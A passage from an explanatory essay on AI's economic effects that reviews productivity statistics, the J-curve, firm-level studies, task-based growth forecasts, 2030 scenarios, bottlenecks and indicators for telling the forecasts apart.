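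More recent figures for the information sector look stronger. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. Output per worker in the economy as a whole rose by 2.2%. If the sector produces about 5% of national output, its extra six points of growth would add roughly 0.3 points to the national figure.

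This is the most promising sign of AI in the industry data, but it covers only one year. The information sector includes data centres, so it sells AI services as well as using them. Some of the increase may come from booming sales of computing power rather than from journalists, broadcasters and programmers getting more done. To show that AI is raising productivity generally, economists would need to see similar accelerations in industries that use AI heavily but do not sell it, such as finance.

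### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for weak early productivity figures. When a bank adopts AI, it may spend months cleaning up customer records, retraining staff and rewriting procedures. This complementary investment uses working hours now and raises output later, as building a new branch does. Statisticians count the branch as output but leave out most of the reorganisation, so the bank seems to produce less per hour than it does.

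The error later reverses. The reorganised bank serves more customers, but because statisticians never counted the reorganisation as capital, they treat the extra output as a gain in total factor productivity. In growth rates, the relation is approximately

measured growth = true growth − (I × gᵢ) + (K × gₖ),

where growth means total factor productivity growth. I is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and gᵢ is how fast that investment grows. K is the share of output earned by the unmeasured capital that firms have built up, and gₖ is how fast that capital grows.

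Suppose true growth is 1% a year throughout. Early on, unmeasured investment is small but growing fast. Later it levels off, while firms earn more from what they have already built:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True growth | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Unmeasured investment | 2% × 30% = −0.6 | 4% × 2% = −0.1 |
| Unmeasured capital | 0.5% × 20% = +0.1 | 5% × 10% = +0.5 |
| Measured growth | 0.5% | 1.4% |

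Measured growth almost triples although true growth never changes. An economist who knew only the official figures would see a disappointing start followed by a boom.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to computer hardware and software. They estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Because nobody records most of the investment, they inferred its size from companies' stock-market values. This is a serious weakness for studying AI today, because if overly optimistic investors have pushed up AI companies' share prices, the method will overestimate the value of the unrecorded investment.

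### Testing it on firms

The most detailed test of the J-curve comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI and linked the answers to records of each plant's performance. Their data cover 2017 and 2021, before generative AI tools became widely available, so they concern machine learning in production.

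McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was followed by productivity losses at first. Plants with a one-standard-deviation higher score for AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. To estimate the causal effect, the researchers also compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They estimated a loss of about 44%, but this applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on that expertise, and they do not regard it as typical. Managers who report no shortage of AI expertise may also run different kinds of plants. The evidence that AI caused early losses is therefore stronger than the evidence about their size.

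McElheran and colleagues also looked for signs of what went wrong. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting in production, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Older plants did worst, and about half of their losses were associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as tracking production targets. These are real disruptions, whereas in the original J-curve the early weakness comes from what statisticians fail to count. Both can happen together, but only the undercounting means that the economy is already doing better than the figures show.

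Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same increase was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%.

A firm can grow faster after a loss without coming out ahead. If a plant's productivity falls by 10% and then grows by 11%, it is only back where it started. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains outweighed the losses, because they did not know exactly what year each plant adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. Leaving out firms that closed also makes the later results look better. The study supports a dip followed by recovery, but it does not yet support the full J-curve.

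*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, estimates that adopting generative AI lowered banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points on average. A bank that earned 12% on its shareholders' money would earn less than 8%. That drop seems too large for a technology that most firms still use lightly, although the effect disappeared, as it should, in tests that used a false adoption date of 2020 or assigned adoption at random. Return on equity also depends on loan losses, interest rates and how much a bank borrows, so it is a poor measure of productivity.

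### Can productivity data count against AI?

The main objection to the J-curve is that if both weak and strong productivity fit the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, productivity data cannot test that claim. *The Innovation Tax* describes the fall in banks' returns as "the classic signature of a general-purpose technology in its early diffusion stage", but if returns had risen, others could have cited the rise as proof that AI was transforming banking. Slok is unsure whether AI has a J-curve effect.

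The objection is right about productivity figures alone. Many failed investments also begin with a loss, so an early loss doesn't show whether a technology is promising or bad. Even Syverson (2026), who helped develop the J-curve, calls AI only "plausibly the newest general purpose technology" and leaves open how large any acceleration will be. But economists can also check the J-curve's predictions about things other than national productivity.

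First, firms should be making large complementary investments. Under the formula, unmeasured investment has to rise by about half a per cent of output to hide half a percentage point of growth in a given year. In the United States, that is roughly $150 billion more than the year before. After three years of this, firms would be spending $450 billion a year more on reorganisation than when they started, about two and a half times what Menlo Ventures expects businesses to spend on AI itself in 2026.

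Such spending is possible, since firms that bought computers often spent several times the computers' price on reorganising. But most firms using AI told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing to use it. Unmeasured investment could still be large if a few big companies do most of it. On present evidence, though, light use of AI explains the weak productivity figures better than large unmeasured investment.

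A second prediction is that early adopters gain first, especially those that reorganised. The European study supports this, because firms that also invested in software, data and training gained more from AI. The American factory data support it in part, for younger plants. The study of S&P 500 companies does not, but few of those companies were heavy users. A better test would take firms that adopted AI at the same time and compare those that reorganised with those that only bought subscriptions. If the two groups did equally well, a lack of complementary investment would not be holding AI back.

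The delay should also end. In the formula, the downward error depends on how fast unmeasured investment is growing, so it shrinks once that investment levels off, even if firms keep spending heavily. Measured productivity should then catch up without further improvement in AI. If firms finished reorganising and their productivity still had not improved several years later, the J-curve could no longer explain the weak figures.

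Electricity and computing each took about 25 years to go from their 1% dates to a productivity surge, but this history is only a rough guide to how long AI will take. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in the data. Messer runs a company that sells AI and so has a reason to expect quick results, but the forecast is specific enough to be tested.

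## What the evidence implies for economic forecasts

Economists who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology can still differ tenfold in their estimates of how much it will add to growth. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the lowest of the well-known forecasts is too low, but it gives little support to forecasts of growth above 10% a year. In the most detailed scenario with growth that fast, AI's share of all work grows about twentyfold between mid-2026 and the start of 2030.

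### Size and date

Suppose a survey finds that 5% of firms rely on AI for much of their work, and another survey two years later finds 10%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 30% fits both readings exactly, and so does one with a ceiling of 90%:

| Years after the first survey | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 30% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 23% | 29% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 32% | 65% |

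After four years, the two curves are two percentage points apart, a smaller gap than the seven-point jump when the Census Bureau reworded its question in 2025. After ten years, one is more than twice as high as the other. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a high ceiling is more likely, because most sectors should end up using it. But forecasters can't infer from that label exactly where the ceiling is, how fast firms will approach it or how much they will gain from using AI.

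The ceiling can also move. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model a group of related technologies, each of which grows according to

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u),

where y is the technology's level of development or use, r its growth rate and u its ceiling. The ceiling rises as related technologies develop, so a technology that has levelled off can start growing again. If AI use stalled because companies could not trust its answers, for example, better checking software could restart it. When Roman and Bertolotti add investment to the model, too much of it can cause booms and busts. The model is theoretical and cannot predict when a bust would come, but it is a reason not to treat the first plateau in AI use as the last.

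Some forecasters estimate AI's effect by assuming it will match that of an earlier technology. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use two precedents. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–32, as electricity spread. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the digital boom of 1996–2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

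That estimate depends on the precedent chosen. A forecaster who started from the five-country study that found no general boost from electric power would expect much smaller gains. The timing of the gains is just as uncertain. Aghion and Bunel allow about thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so in 2024 they expected gains within a few years. Under the 1% rule that historians used for electricity and computing, the gains would come in 2043 or later.

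### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu proposed a way to estimate AI's effect from individual tasks. If tasks worth 10% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 2% more from the same inputs. Applied to AI, this gives

productivity gain = exposed share of GDP × share profitable to do with AI × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs,

where the gain is in total factor productivity. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two forecasts side by side:

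| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks for which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The tenfold difference comes from more than one input. The largest gap is in exposure. Acemoglu relied on Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings, while Aghion and Bunel preferred a study based on the abilities that jobs require.

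Both papers drew on a study of computer vision for the share of tasks where AI is profitable. The study found that AI was worth its cost in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which would raise the share to about 50% after ten years.

Acemoglu averaged two experiments to estimate the saving in labour costs. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers were 56% more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was too narrow.

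Both papers treat a productivity gain as an equal cost saving, which slightly overstates the saving. A worker who produces 40% more per hour for the same wage costs 29% less per unit, because 1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29.

Other plausible inputs produce estimates almost anywhere in between. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity?* (2025) reports that a group of OECD economists expects 0.3 to 0.7 points in the United States. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with newer studies and counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

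New evidence cannot explain all the disagreement among forecasts. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists three forecasts published between March and June 2023 that range from 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The formula also omits innovation spawning. It counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. For an early electric factory, it would have included the saving on coal but not the gain from rearranging the machines. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the formula should therefore underestimate its long-run effect. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate may be too low because it ignores AI's use in research, or too high if a few large technology companies keep new competitors out.

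### What the new evidence changes

Task ratings have not settled which exposure figure is right, since those from three AI models released in 2025 averaged from 14% to 51%. Records of actual use are more helpful. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that in late 2025, people already used Claude significantly for tasks that take up about 14% of working time. That figure gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists and leaves out tasks with little use. Acemoglu's 20% was meant to cover a whole decade, so it now looks low.

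Even for those tasks, people do most of the work without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI was involved about 10% of the time in mid-2026, a judgement they base on the Census Bureau's surveys. The two forecasts have much higher figures, 23% and 50%, but these are for the mid-2030s.

Falling prices support the higher figure. Zhu estimates that quality-adjusted AI prices fall by 40% a year, which is close to the fastest case Aghion and Bunel considered, in which costs fall by 50% a year and AI becomes profitable for about 80% of exposed tasks. But price is probably not the main obstacle now, because most firms that pay for AI spend little on it.

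The saving per task is still uncertain because trials with software developers gave conflicting results. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI raised output per task by 35% to 57% in mid-2026. That estimate could be too high if it leaves out some of the work of checking what AI produces.

With their starting values, the formula gives a rough estimate of AI's total effect on productivity so far:

0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25%.

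Here 0.30 is the logarithm of a 35% gain and 0.60 is labour's share of income. A 57% gain would give 0.38%. On these estimates, AI would already have produced between two fifths and three fifths of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. If AI was involved 5% of the time instead of 10%, the gain would be growing roughly at the pace he forecast. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that his forecast is too low.

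Acemoglu also takes seriously the possibility of a much larger change. In July 2026, he and more than 200 other economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter calling for more research before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

Aghion and Bunel's forecast requires much faster diffusion. Their inputs imply that AI will be involved in 30% of all tasks by 2034, up from 1.4% in mid-2026 on Korinek and colleagues' figures. That share would have to grow by about 47% a year for eight years. This pace is possible, since the share of American employees who use AI daily grew by 60% in the year to August 2026, but growth along an S-curve slows as it approaches the ceiling.

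### Checking and reorganisation

Frey expects AI to add less to growth than computers did, because computers made information faster to find without making it less reliable. A document found online was the same as the one in the library, whereas AI writes a new document that may contain errors that are hard to spot, so someone with expertise still has to check it. In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, and the opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did.

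Frey expects the problem to grow as AI systems do more on their own, because a system that moves money or changes software can do more damage than a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph. Firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts may also end up with too few people who can check AI's work.

This argument is strongest in fields like law and medicine, where someone is responsible for the result and no computer can confirm it. It is weaker in mathematics and parts of software development, where computers can check much of AI's work. Frey's forecast is also compatible with large gains. If the digital boom added 0.8 points a year to American labour productivity growth, AI could add less than that and still have several times the effect Acemoglu expected.

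In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold "over decades". Narayanan told O'Reilly in an interview that adoption does not follow the same logic as progress in AI itself, because it depends on how quickly people change their habits and organisations find new business models. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes another part of their argument, that the tasks easiest to test are the least like real professional work, so benchmarks make AI seem more useful than it is.

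Surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor on reorganisation, since most firms using AI told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing in order to use it. But use inside companies can speed up without decades of learning, as it did in early 2026 among both new and old ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Firms may be able to use a better chatbot within weeks but still need years to redesign their work around it.

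### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues extend the task formula to include investment, wages and unemployment, and calculate three scenarios for the United States. They do not say how likely each one is. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and its parent company sells AI, but the inputs are public and anyone can change them. The main inputs and results are:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
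|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is involved in them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all tasks | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Extra output per task with AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

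In the model, GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 15.4% means that GDP rises by 16.6% a year, which would double the economy in about four and a half years.

In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity rises by 13%. GDP rises by much more because AI takes over work from people and companies build 56% more capital to run it. Total labour income is just 0.5% higher than without AI. Pay rises by about a third in manual and other jobs that AI does not affect, but many office workers lose their jobs or earn less.

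These scenarios would require AI's share of all tasks to grow by about 35%, 85% or 140% a year from mid-2026. The recent 60% rise in daily use at work falls between the rates for the modest and substantial scenarios. The comparison is rough because someone who starts using AI every day may still use it for few tasks. It is too early to tell from GDP figures which scenario is closest, since almost all the differences between them appear after 2027.

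Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and spread quickly through office work. It also reports that some outside economists saw this scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with industry productivity figures, which show only early and uncertain signs of an effect.

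In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They suggest thinking first about how rich a country could become. Annual growth of 4.7% doubles an economy in 15 years. At 16.6%, the rate in the extreme scenario, an economy would become ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

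In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it produced. Firms would need enough buyers to justify investing in the extra output. Losses from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively.

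Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario suggests that a short burst of growth needs less than this. In their model, growth passes 15% even though AI affects only office and professional work, and faster research in the rest of the economy adds very little. But the model assumes that AI improves rapidly, and it stops in 2030, while use is still rising steeply. Growth would slow once AI had spread through most office work, unless AI kept improving quickly or reached physical work too.

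Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be wrong, because growth of 12% would contradict their argument. Their baseline still implies that AI adds two or three percentage points to annual growth, several times Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

### The slowest step

AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas electric motors could not design the factories that made the best use of them. AI can also help with research, including research on AI. If it does both well, the long delays seen with electricity and computers may not be a good guide to AI.

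A simple growth model shows why some people expect an explosion. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start with a model in which long-run growth in output per person is

g / (1 − α),

where g is the rate at which technology improves and α is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over more tasks. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is about 1.7% when capital earns 40% of income and 10% when it earns 90%. Machines can produce more machines, so the economy depends less and less on the number of workers.

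But machines have been taking over tasks for at least 200 years, and for most of the twentieth century neither the growth rate nor capital's share of income kept rising. Aghion and colleagues explain this with an idea from the economist William Baumol. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its products get cheap and people spend a larger share of their money on everything else, so growth depends on work that is essential but hard to improve.

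The economist Diane Coyle writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. The modern economy depends on electricity, yet generating it accounts for only about 2% of British GDP.

How much such bottlenecks matter depends on how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. Suppose AI does a share s of all work for free, people do the rest, and labour is the only scarce input. Output per worker can then rise to at most

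(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times its original level. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0 if the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and higher if people can use more of what has become cheap in place of what has not. If AI does 30% of the work, the maximum gain is 43% when σ is 0 and 104% when σ is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. The limit disappears as σ approaches 1, and they note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

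This helps explain why Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* is much more optimistic. In its simulations, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Epoch AI says the timing depends on the same uncertain assumption about how strongly tasks limit one another.

A bottleneck limits the total gain from AI more than it limits the growth rate along the way. If AI doubled output, it would add about 2.3% a year if the doubling took 30 years and about 15% a year if it took five. Ruling out a short period of very fast growth therefore also requires showing that adoption will be slow.

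Jones and Tonetti give another reason why early adoption may add little. In their study of past automation, firms switch a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Gains come afterward, as machines improve. How quickly AI improves after firms adopt it could therefore matter as much as how many firms adopt it.

Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that models like theirs assume innovation is spread evenly over all tasks. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to work on whatever was holding them back. If clinical trials became the slowest part of drug development, for instance, a company that found a faster way to run them could make a fortune. This objection is good when the obstacle is technical, but less convincing when it is a safety law or patients' wish to see a human doctor.

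Research has bottlenecks too, because even automated AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Still, METR's evidence suggests that AI has already helped to speed up research at Anthropic. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore goes too far when it argues that running more automated researchers would add nothing unless their ideas were better than those of the best people. But even at Anthropic, doubling the rate of progress may take about ten times as much research labour.

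Korinek and colleagues find that, across the whole economy, extra research raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In their model, research spending grows with GDP, so an economy that is 5% larger does about 5% more research, which raises annual productivity growth from 1% to at most 1.05%. They call this a lower bound because in their model better research does not lead to better AI.

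Installing AI faces similar limits. Suppose a hospital needs eight months to connect an AI system to its records, then sixteen months for safety approval, contracts and agreement with staff. Even if AI cut the connection work to a week, the hospital would still wait more than sixteen months. New companies could avoid some of this by building their procedures around AI from the start, much as new factories adopted unit drive first. But they would still need customers, licences and, in many industries, buildings.

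The argument that AI can speed up its own spread is therefore most convincing for software and other office work that needs little outside approval. It is much weaker for health care, construction and manufacturing.

### Indicators to watch

The following measures would help to separate the forecasts:

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Would raise a forecast | Would lower a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
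| Businesses using AI | 25% in November 2026 | About 35% by late 2027 | About 28% by late 2027 |
| Employees using AI daily | 16% in August 2026 | Continued growth of 50% or more a year, including outside technology and finance | Growth stops while most employees still use AI rarely |
| AI users that have changed nothing to use it | 64% of firms in the winter of 2025–26 | A large fall | Little change as use grows |
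| Time saved after checking | Mixed results for software developers | Clear gains on complex work | Checking still cancels most of the gains |
| Productivity in industries that use AI heavily but do not sell it | No general acceleration | Several years of faster growth than in other industries | No difference despite heavy use |
| Time from discovery to product outside the AI industry | No good data | Much shorter delays | Faster discoveries but the same delays |

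The figures for businesses come from fitting two S-curves to the Census Bureau's results of 17.3% in November 2025 and 25.0% a year later. The curve with a ceiling of 30% implies about 28% by late 2027, and the curve with a ceiling of 90% implies about 35%. The survey is large enough to distinguish between these two forecasts, provided the bureau does not change its question again.

The first two indicators mostly affect when the gains will come, while the time saved, net of time spent checking, affects how large they will be. More reorganisation should raise a long-term forecast, but it could lower measured productivity for a few years, as in the J-curve.

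Higher benchmark scores and more data-centre construction should change a forecast much less, because neither shows that other industries are getting more done. AI's share of total spending is also hard to interpret. It could rise because more firms depend on AI or because a few firms are spending heavily, and it could fall because firms have lost interest or because AI has become cheap and commonplace.
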